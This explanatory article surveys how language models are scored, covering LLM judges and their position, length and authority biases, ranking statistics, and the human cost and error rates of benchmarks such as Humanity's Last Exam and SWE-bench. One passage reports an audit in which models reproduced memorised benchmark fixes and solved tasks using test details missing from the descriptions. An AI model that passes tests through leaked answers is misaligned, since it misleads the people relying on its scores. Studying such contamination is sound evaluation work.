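# Judge bias and human cost in the evaluation of language models

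## Two ways to score a language model, and the objection to each

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and evaluating one means scoring how well it does so. Nearly all scores are produced in one of two ways. In reference-based evaluation, someone prepares an answer, a label or a text in advance, and the score measures how well the model's output matches it. In preference-based evaluation, a person or another language model rates the output, or picks the better of two outputs, without a prepared answer. The score records the ratings or how often the model's output is picked. A language model used to rate or compare outputs is called a judge, or evaluator model.

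*GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objects that existing methods "inevitably need human intervention or introduce test bias caused by evaluator models". Test bias here means a systematic error in a model's score that comes from the evaluator rather than the quality of the output. Whether the objection is fair depends on how the scoring works in practice.

### One question, scored both ways

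*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) applies both kinds of scoring to a single conversation. The conversation opens with a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a fixed set of test questions on 57 subjects. The question asks what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The correct option is (A), the money supply will increase, and the prompt asks for the answer only. Two models replied, LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. One reply repeated option (A) word for word. The other gave the same content in its own words, saying that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply.

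Even here the scoring rule matters. Under exact-match scoring, the first reply passes and the second fails, though both are right. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are more lenient because they count the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference. The second reply contains four of the five words in "the money supply will increase", but so does "the money supply will decrease", which is wrong. Code allows a better method that isn't available for most prose. On a benchmark such as HumanEval, the tester runs the model's program against prepared test cases and gives full marks to any program that passes them.

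The user then asks for three examples of how this affects their daily life. No answer key could list every good reply. LLaMA-13B repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna-13B wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. Zheng and colleagues gave the exchange to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model, and asked which assistant had answered better. GPT-4 chose Vicuna-13B and called its answer relevant and accurate. Most readers would make the same choice, but the answer was not entirely accurate. Vicuna-13B had written that the central bank's bond buying may push mortgage rates up, when such purchases ordinarily push them down. The score records only which assistant GPT-4 chose, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 missed this error.

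*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where people, instead of a model, choose the better answer. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The researchers chose comparisons over grades because so many strangers share no grading standard.

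In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between the two methods. Prepared answers let the tester control what the test covers, while user votes reflect what people want from a model. They define the preference-based family by these user votes. Qiao and colleagues also include judge models, and this wider definition is more useful because votes from GPT-4 are counted the same way as votes from people.

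The argument for using language models as judges is that they cost less than human evaluators and often agree with them. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

### What the judge receives and returns

A judge works from a written prompt. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the prompt contains the text to grade, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation.

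In single-answer grading, also called pointwise grading, the judge reads one answer and returns a number, commonly from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise ranking, the judge orders a whole set of answers at once. Any of these formats can include a rubric, which is a list of criteria the judge should reward. MindEval, a test built on simulated mental-health conversations, uses a five-point scale that covers empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness.

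In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 1,225 for fifty. Grading each answer on its own avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single grades may miss small differences and may shift when the judge changes. The two formats can also give conflicting results. Li and colleagues point out that an answer graded 5 does not reliably beat one graded 4 when the same judge compares them directly.

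*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the mismatch between grades and pairwise verdicts, using two small OpenAI judges and 29 questions, each with two good answers. Over 50 repeats, the average gap between the two answers' grades was 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge graded one set of answers significantly higher overall. The same judges still picked winners in pairwise mode. A pairwise win may therefore reflect a large difference in quality or almost none.

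### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, but it depends on the opponents. Suppose model A is compared only with model B and wins 60 of 100 comparisons, while B is also compared with a weak model C and wins 90 of 100. B then has the higher win rate, 65% (130 of 200) against A's 60%, although A beat B head to head.

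The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model one strength coefficient, written ξ. The probability that model m beats model m′ depends only on the difference between their coefficients:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only the differences between coefficients matter, so one of them can be set to zero. In the example, A beat B at odds of 60 to 40, which puts A's coefficient ln(1.5), or 0.41, above B's. B beat C at odds of 90 to 10, which puts B's coefficient ln(9), or 2.20, above C's.

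| Model | Comparisons won | Win rate | Bradley-Terry coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 60% | 2.60 |
| B | 130 of 200 | 65% | 2.20 |
| C | 10 of 100 | 10% | 0 |

Now A leads. The fit also predicts a contest that never took place: A should beat C about 93% of the time.

For this to work, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the comparisons must come from an unbiased sampling process, and a chain of match-ups must connect every pair of models, as A connects to C through B. The formula also assumes that the models can be ranked in a single order, because it gives each model one number. Li and colleagues note that judges do not always rank that consistently; a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If those preferences are equally strong, the fit gives all three models the same coefficient, which hides the cycle.

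Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still ranks models this way, according to its *FAQ*. It publishes the results as points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the top three scores for 16 to 22 November 2026 as 1527, 1520 and 1513. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a seven-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons. IT之家 therefore treats gaps inside the margin of error as ties. Chiang and colleagues took similar care in their ranking method, in which a model drops a place only for each rival whose whole confidence interval lies above its own.

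The formula treats every vote the same, whoever cast it. If a judge replaces the public and favors one model, that bias raises the model's coefficient and makes the model appear stronger than it is.

### The objection as GameEval made it

Qiao and colleagues object to human cost and to bias from evaluator models. Human cost affects both families of methods. They argue that good reference answers are expensive and slow to produce, and that collecting preferences from people also takes "substantial human resources". Evaluator bias arises only where a model does the judging. A tester who wants open-ended questions can therefore pay people or accept a judge model's bias, and Qiao and colleagues argue that existing methods offer no other option.

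The paper grants that references give an objective and reliable assessment, but cost is not its only objection to them. It adds that complex or open-ended tasks may have several valid solutions, which makes comparison with one standard answer unreasonable however much was spent on writing it. The paper also mentions that test questions may have been in a model's training data, and calls the result "test time bias". This is a real but separate problem, because the error comes from the questions and not from an evaluator.

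As evidence of judge bias, Qiao and colleagues cited Dubois and colleagues, who had found that automatic evaluators favour longer outputs and models trained on the evaluator's own outputs. *GameEval* does not measure judge bias itself. It proposes having models play conversational games and scoring them by who wins. The paper lists "eliminating testing bias" among its contributions, but claims only to reduce it in the introduction and conclusion. A single remaining evaluator effect would refute the stronger claim. The paper's argument can support only the weaker one, and testing that would require measuring bias under both the old method and the new one. The paper reports neither measurement.

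### Bias and noise

A judge's verdicts can be wrong because of noise or bias, which need different fixes. Noise is random, so the same judge may choose differently between the same two answers on another run. Bias pushes verdicts in the same direction every time.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge prefers the style of one and picks it 55% of the time. After 100 comparisons the standard error is about five percentage points, so the result is still compatible with a tie. More comparisons reduce this random error but not the judge's bias, and after 10,000 the standard error is half a percentage point and the false lead looks certain. On the chess scale, 55% is a lead of about 35 points, nearly the whole distance between first and eighteenth place in that November ranking.

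Yagubyan's repeated runs show how large the noise can be. On average, 13.6% of the 50 runs on a question disagreed with the majority verdict, and on 28% of the questions more than 20% did. The questions were chosen to be hard, with two good answers each, so ordinary comparisons may be steadier. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But that verdict reflects only the judge's usual preference, which may be biased. One of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, favored the first-presented answer in its majority verdict on 21 of the 29 questions, even after 50 runs on each. Testers can cancel a position bias by showing each pair in both orders, but this does not cancel a bias toward a style, because an answer keeps its style in either position.

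The experiments in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) show that a judge can still be noisy when its temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in its output, is set to zero. Many testers treat such a judge as noiseless. The experiments also show that re-running one judge does not reveal how much the results depend on the choice of judge. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every re-run of the main judge, but only 8 held under every judge.

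Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, turned the distinction into a formula. Let a benchmark have n questions, with m answers per question from the model under test and K judges drawn from a panel of T. Write V for the variance that each source contributes to a single grade. The variance of the model's average score is then

$$V_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{question}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{mK}\right) + \frac{T-K}{T-1}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{K}$$

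The three terms inside the brackets are noise: differences in difficulty between questions, variation in the model's answers and a remainder. All three shrink as n grows. The last term, outside the brackets, comes from each judge's habitual leniency or strictness toward the model and contains neither n nor m.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the terms on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, with one answer per question and one judge, the three noise terms total about 0.04 and the judge term is 0.95. Using ten times as many questions would cut the noise to 0.004 but leave the judge term at 0.95. The choice of judge also affected the ranking, with three different models taking first place across five judges. If each judge had been equally strict toward every model, the ranking would have stayed the same.

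Using the whole panel makes the last term vanish, but it removes only part of the bias. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge against the panel's average, so, as they acknowledge, a fault that all the judges share stays in the average. Extra judges help only to the extent that their errors differ. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between votes of 0.944 to 0.972 in juries of Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 in juries of MiniMax judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, five votes correlated at 0.95 carry about as much information as one.

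### Where the two families overlap

Reference-based and preference-based scoring can overlap, because a judge can be given a reference. Zheng and colleagues list reference-guided grading among their judge formats, and in Li and colleagues' scheme the reference is an optional input to any judge. Testers do this for cases like the Federal Reserve question, where a judge with the key could recognise that the free-form sentence means the same as option (A), while an exact-match program would reject it. The tester then pays for the reference and still depends on the judge to read it correctly, so both objections can apply to one score.

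Several kinds of evidence bear on the two objections. Cost records and error audits show what human answers and grading require. Controlled experiments test judges for bias by changing one feature of an answer, having judges grade their own writing, or comparing their grades with and without access to the correct answer. Rankings show whether these biases move models up or down, and statistical theory sets limits on how far a few human labels can correct them. Trials of other methods, including conversational games, test whether an evaluation can work without either an answer key or a judge.

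## Cost records and error audits: what human answers and human grading take

Qiao and colleagues called good reference answers expensive and slow to obtain, but gave no figures. Teams that build benchmarks have since published figures for four costs. The first is writing the questions, and the second is writing and checking the answers. The third is grading, which requires people to read what each model produces if the test asks for free-form work, such as a report or a working program. The fourth is replacing the test, which means writing and checking again, once models score close to the maximum or have seen the answers in training.

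### What four benchmarks took to build

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short or multiple-choice answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they collected the questions from volunteers competing for prizes. The other three projects test longer work. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded the attempts against rubrics. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) also used rubrics to grade reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare each model's work with a human expert's.

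| Benchmark | Contributors | Items | Recorded time or money | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Nearly 1,000, from over 500 institutions | 2,500 public questions | $500,000 in prizes | One to three expert reviews, then a second round for approval |
| PaperBench | One original author per paper, with the builders | 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria | Multiple weeks per rubric | Review, revision and sign-off |
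| ProfBench | 38 annotators | 80 tasks, each with about 15 to 60 criteria | 10 to 20 hours per task | A reviewer's approval at each stage |
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 1,320 tasks | About 7 hours of expert work per task | Five human reviews per task on average |

Only the HLE paper reports a dollar figure, and it understates the cost of the labour. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They average $200 per public question, but at most 550 questions won a prize, and the other contributors worked for co-authorship.

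Among the other projects, ProfBench took its annotators between 800 and 1,600 hours in total, not counting reviewers' time. GDPval's tasks represent about 9,200 hours of professional work, and its builders then collected some 6,600 reviews. Both teams say they paid well but don't give a rate. The builders of these projects had large budgets and chose to describe their effort. OpenAI built two of the projects, and the chip maker Nvidia built a third. Teams that spent little or kept no count are missing, so these figures can't show what a typical benchmark requires.

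The four projects also pay for human work at different times. HLE accepts only short answers that are easy to verify, so a small model, o3-mini, can compare each final answer with the key. Nearly all of HLE's human cost therefore comes before the first model is tested, and it is spread across every model tested afterward. Projects that grade reports or replications must pay graders again for each new model, unless an LLM judge replaces them.

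### Why the price of a question rises

HLE's contributors could submit a question only after leading models had failed it. Every model had to fail a short-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right by luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The public set has 2,500 questions, or one for about every 28 attempts, and others went into a private set.

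A simple formula shows how this depends on the models. Let c be the cost of one attempt at a question, s the share of attempts that defeat the models, and r the share of those that survive review. Then

$$\text{cost per accepted question} = \frac{c}{s \cdot r}$$

For HLE's public set, s and r were each about 0.19. If a new generation of models could correctly answer half of the questions that the previous generation got wrong, s would halve and the price of an accepted question would double, even at the same rate of pay.

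Answers at the edge of a field are also harder to check, because few people can judge them and one reviewer may not be enough. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report cases in which only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled whether an answer was right. Some of the questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which an outsider cannot look up.

The filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail and the question looks hard. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models "failed" all of them, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. As models get better at sound questions, faulty ones make up a larger share of those that remain. A hard test therefore needs more checking per question than an easy one.

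### Errors that survive paid checking

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asked reviewers whether each question met the guidelines and did not expect them to verify the full solution. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. It also reports an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading.

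The organisers' figures are lower than FutureHouse's. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on about 18% of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. When they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer disagreed, the figure rose to 25%, so part of the dispute with FutureHouse is about how to count errors. For the whole public set, they estimate 15.4%, after two audits in which students from leading US universities each time solved 200 questions in full. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

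Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and an internal team made the decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scoring, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise to decide, so the 73% of questions that were repaired or left uncertain are not necessarily all faulty.

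Their test scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. In the team's judgement, then, about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect a score.

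One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Answerers had to give the share of the draft that the second model would accept if both were the same model. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The reviewers ruled that the answer is exactly 1, because the rounding comes from the hardware and not the algorithm. An expert had written the original key, yet a model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong every time. Repeating the test cannot remove such an error, and it cannot remove a judge's bias either.

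Correcting the faults raised all seven models' scores on the whole exam by between 7.8 and 11.5 points but left their ranking unchanged, except for breaking a tie for fourth place. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The gains call for some caution because models helped to find the faults and propose repairs. Although people made the final decisions, the corrected keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give.

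Program tests can be wrong, just as written answers can. SWE-bench gives a model a fault to repair in public software, then runs tests that the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI worked with engineers to remove bad tasks from the benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, for about 5,100 reviews, and the 500 tasks that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

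That percentage applies only to the hard tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case the test called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gave the function another name failed. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests also checked two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

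OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a human researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken (27.4% of the set), and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number may be higher.

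Some errors on this benchmark can raise scores. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, although only about 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that it passed anyway. The engineers named overly lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and a model may pass these with an incomplete repair.

### Paying again for a worn-out test

Even a test without errors becomes less useful as scores rise. HLE exists because leading models had passed 90% on the older MMLU questions, which left little room to tell them apart. No model exceeded 9% on HLE when its builders first tested it. By February 2026, Zhai and colleagues had measured 40% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions. Scores rose faster on SWE-Bench Pro, where the top pass rate went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

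Leaks further shorten a benchmark's useful life. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns to test what they had memorized from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not.

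Builders can protect a test by keeping part of it private, but then they pay for questions that outside researchers cannot use. ProfBench planned to release only half of its dataset, which doubles the cost of each public task. HLE also has a private set, and its organisers plan a version that they will keep updating.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro took their tasks from the history of existing software, whose programmers had already written the tests for their own purposes. This saved the cost of writing new material but brought in both the leaks and the ill-fitting tests. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write purpose-built benchmarks, which means paying for the human work that the earlier sets avoided. AI makes the audits cheaper, since agents can run the tests and inspect the code, but OpenAI still sent the 286 suspect tasks to five engineers each, for more than 1,400 reviews.

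### Grading long answers

Starace and colleagues divided the grading of each PaperBench replication into criteria that an expert familiar with the paper could each check in under 15 minutes. Papers average 416 criteria, which puts the upper limit at 104 hours per attempt, and human graders took tens of hours in trials. A judge built on o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt. If a person needs 20 hours, the judge is cheaper at any wage above $3.30 an hour.

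The best judges reached an F1 score of 0.83 to 0.84 against human verdicts. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds. Starace and colleagues averaged it over passes and fails, and random guessing scored 0.49. They regard the o3-mini judge as a reasonable stand-in for a person. A judge built on GPT-4o cost $120 per attempt and scored 0.73, so more expensive judges were not always better.

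The price of judging can fall much further when the criteria are easy to apply. Wang and colleagues ran dozens of judges on half of ProfBench and counted the cost of all input and output text. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46 and scored 79.2 on a 100-point version of the same measure. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, cost $0.70 with its reasoning effort adjusted to the type of criterion, and scored 78.7. At such prices, machine grading adds little to the cost of a test this size, and writing the rubric becomes the main expense.

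### How often human graders agree

A judge cannot be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with one another, and human agreement varies by task. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed around 80% of the time on chat answers. For GDPval, where professionals compare finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks, Patwardhan and colleagues report that human graders agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader they trained for the purpose agreed with the humans 66% of the time.

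The five-point gap looks small partly because chance produces much of the agreement. If we ignore ties and each side wins half the time, two graders choosing at random would agree in 50% of cases. On that assumption, the human graders' agreement is 21 points above chance and the automated grader's is 16 points above, about three quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders and do not consider the automated one a full substitute.

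ProfBench's graders agreed far more closely. Two further experts repeated 1,127 of the verdicts, and agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their task was narrower, since each expert only decided whether a report met one written criterion. Rubric review had also removed much of the room for disagreement beforehand, with reviewers marking 41.4% of the annotators' criteria as needing improvement. High agreement of this kind shows that the criteria are clear, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones. The choice of criteria in a rubric reflects the judgment of one annotator and one or two reviewers.

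People sometimes disagree because their tastes differ, not because one of them is mistaken. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 paid participants in the US and the UK talk to pairs of anonymous models and choose between them. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A tester who pays for people's preferences has to decide whose to collect, however large the budget. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and so has an interest in the finding that careful recruitment matters, but the sample is large enough that the age difference is hard to dismiss.

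Human graders may also recognise which model produced the work they are grading. GDPval removed model names from the files, but differences in style remained. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Paid experts may therefore still be biased for or against a particular developer.

### A budget for one model

GDPval's published procedure makes it possible to estimate what human grading costs. The builders graded models on 220 tasks. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each result, which gives

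$$220 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}980 \text{ comparisons per model.}$$

Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes at least 1,980 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. At the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid their participants, that would cost £17,820 per model, or nearly £125,000 for the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues compared. These are minimum figures, because Petrova and colleagues hired members of the public and GDPval needs lawyers, engineers and nurses. Every extra £10 an hour adds £19,800 per model.

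Human experts would need about 1,540 hours to write the reference answers for those 220 tasks, at seven hours each. Grading a single model takes longer than that, and grading the next model takes just as long again. For open-ended professional work, then, grading takes more human time than writing reference answers. *GameEval* stressed the expense of reference answers and placed grading under preferences.

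A tester could cut the grading time to 220 hours by grading one result per task once. The standard error of a win rate near 50% would then be about 3.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one but not two models of similar strength. The other 1,760 comparisons reduce the error by less than 1,760 independent comparisons would, because they reuse the same 220 tasks. Statistical methods can also reduce the number of human verdicts needed by combining a few of them with many from a judge.

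These figures don't show that a cheaper method measures the same thing. PaperBench has a light version that checks only whether the agent's code looks correct, without running it, which cuts the cost of judging one attempt from $66 to about $10. For the model o1, scores on the light version had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the full test, so they account for less than a quarter of the variation in full-test scores. Average agreement with people can also mislead. An automated grader can match experts 66% of the time whether its errors are spread evenly across models or mostly favour one.

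## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

An experimenter can test whether a judge's errors favour a particular kind of answer by changing one irrelevant feature, such as the answer's length or its place in the prompt, and running the judge again. The content of the answer stays the same. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the judge is re-run with nothing changed, the feature influences the judge.

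In a simple example from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge chooses between two answers that both correctly give the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1) as 11. The experimenters then add a made-up reference to one answer, citing page 45 of a book called *Understanding Basic Arithmetic*. The reference doesn't improve the arithmetic, so the judge should keep its first choice. The paper's framework, CALM, uses a language model to make such edits automatically. It covers 12 suspected biases, and the experimenters tried it on six judges, including ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

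CALM also makes each judge repeat the unedited comparison, which gives a baseline for noise. The effect of an edit is then

$$\text{extra changes} = \text{consistency rate} - \text{robustness rate}$$

where the consistency rate is the share of verdicts that survive a re-run and the robustness rate is the share that survive the edit. ChatGPT kept 90.6% of its verdicts on a re-run but only 56.6% when the two answers changed places, so the change of place accounts for 34 points.

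*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second test, JudgeBiasBench, built from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For features such as length and tone, a model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer had the feature and the better answer lacked it. A stronger model then discarded pairs if the rewrite had reversed their ranking. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. The test doesn't measure how often verdicts change when the judge is run again on the same pair, so part of a low score may be noise.

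The table gives the range across CALM's six judges and across the four prompted judges that did best on JudgeBiasBench: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2.

| Feature changed | CALM: extra verdicts changed (points) | JudgeBiasBench: correct verdicts overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3.8 to 34.0 | 7.9 to 25.4 |
| Length | 2.1 to 11.0 | 11.2 to 30.5 |
| Cited authority | 1.0 to 24.4 | 3.1 to 10.6 |
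| Majority opinion | 13.4 to 30.5 | 8.8 to 22.6 |
| Emotional tone | 19.4 to 34.3 | 3.0 to 8.3 |
| Attractive formatting | not tested | 12.2 to 22.1 |

The two columns measure different things, since CALM counts verdict changes in either direction and JudgeBiasBench counts only those from right to wrong. Both show wide differences between judges. On JudgeBiasBench, models trained specifically for grading did worse than general-purpose ones. Across all features, Prometheus 7B lost 42.4% of its correct verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 10.2%.

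### Position

Position is the easiest feature to test, because the experimenter only has to swap the two answers. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 and found a strong position bias in every judge they tested, mostly toward the first answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tended to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second.

Small models still often change their verdicts when the two answers switch positions. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares how far 21 judges depart from choosing each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from an even split, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points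 away, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Reasoning models and the strongest general models leaned least toward either position.

The position a judge favors can also change with the task. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries, and there the same model had 329 order-dependent pairs and chose the second position both times in 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 of 908 such pairs and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs and only a slight preference for one position. A tester therefore can't use the position bias measured in one paper to correct a judge's results in another setting.

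*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) bases its conclusion that position bias is now negligible on an easy test. Five judges each read two identical answers, and none favoured a position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge can pass this test by noticing that the texts match. Order mattered more when the same judges compared different answers from MT-Bench. Soumik recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflicted, and Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs. A more detailed prompt cut that to 12.5%, so the original ties must often have come from conflicting verdicts rather than from answers the judge thought equal.

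Newer evidence supports the conclusion for strong models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds no position bias in the 2026 language models it tested as judges, but does find it in eight "typed decision models", a cheaper kind of judge. Position bias therefore remains a problem mainly for testers who choose a small or specialised judge to save money.

### What swapping the order repairs

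Suppose a judge picks the first answer 70% of the time when two answers are equally good. If model A always comes first, it wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons against an equally good model, which is a false lead of about 147 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If the tester instead shows every pair in both orders, A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, or 50% overall, and the false lead disappears.

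The verdicts on individual pairs remain unreliable. If the judge's errors in the two orders are independent, A wins both times on 21% of pairs (0.7 × 0.3) and B wins both times on another 21%. The two verdicts conflict on the remaining 58%. A tester who records conflicting verdicts as ties still names a winner for 42% of these evenly matched pairs.

Swapping also leaves real differences looking smaller than they are. Let q be the odds that the judge would prefer A if position had no effect, and let k be the odds that it picks the first of two equal answers. If the two influences multiply, A's win rate over both orders is

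$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{qk}{1+qk} + \frac{q/k}{1+q/k}\right)$$

If q = 1.5, A would win 60% of comparisons with a judge that has no position bias. With a 70% lean to the first position, k is 7/3 and A wins 58.5%, averaged over both orders. With a 90% lean, k is 9 and A wins 53.7%. A still comes out ahead, but the tester needs more comparisons to be sure of it. Swapping the order also doesn't remove any part of A's advantage that comes from length or style.

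### Length and formatting

A fair test of length bias has to separate length from content. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 by padding 23 answers with repeated list items. Soumik used two kinds of pairs. In 50 expansion pairs, a model stretched an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that favors longer answers regardless of content should choose the longer text in both tests, while one that judges by content should choose it only in the truncation pairs.

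All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncation pairs, but they disagreed on the expansions. Soumik scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answers, with a score of −0.12.

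Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers, but it is not clear that Claude prefers concise ones. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six verdicts, and the standard error could be as high as 0.14. It is safer to conclude that Claude showed no preference for padding.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports a length bias in all five of its 2026 language-model judges when extra text is added to the better answer. Judges usually prefer the better answer before it is padded, so the verdicts that changed probably turned against the padded answer. If so, recent judges may have moved from rewarding padding to penalizing it, and a tester who assumes that every judge favors long answers could correct the scores in the wrong direction.

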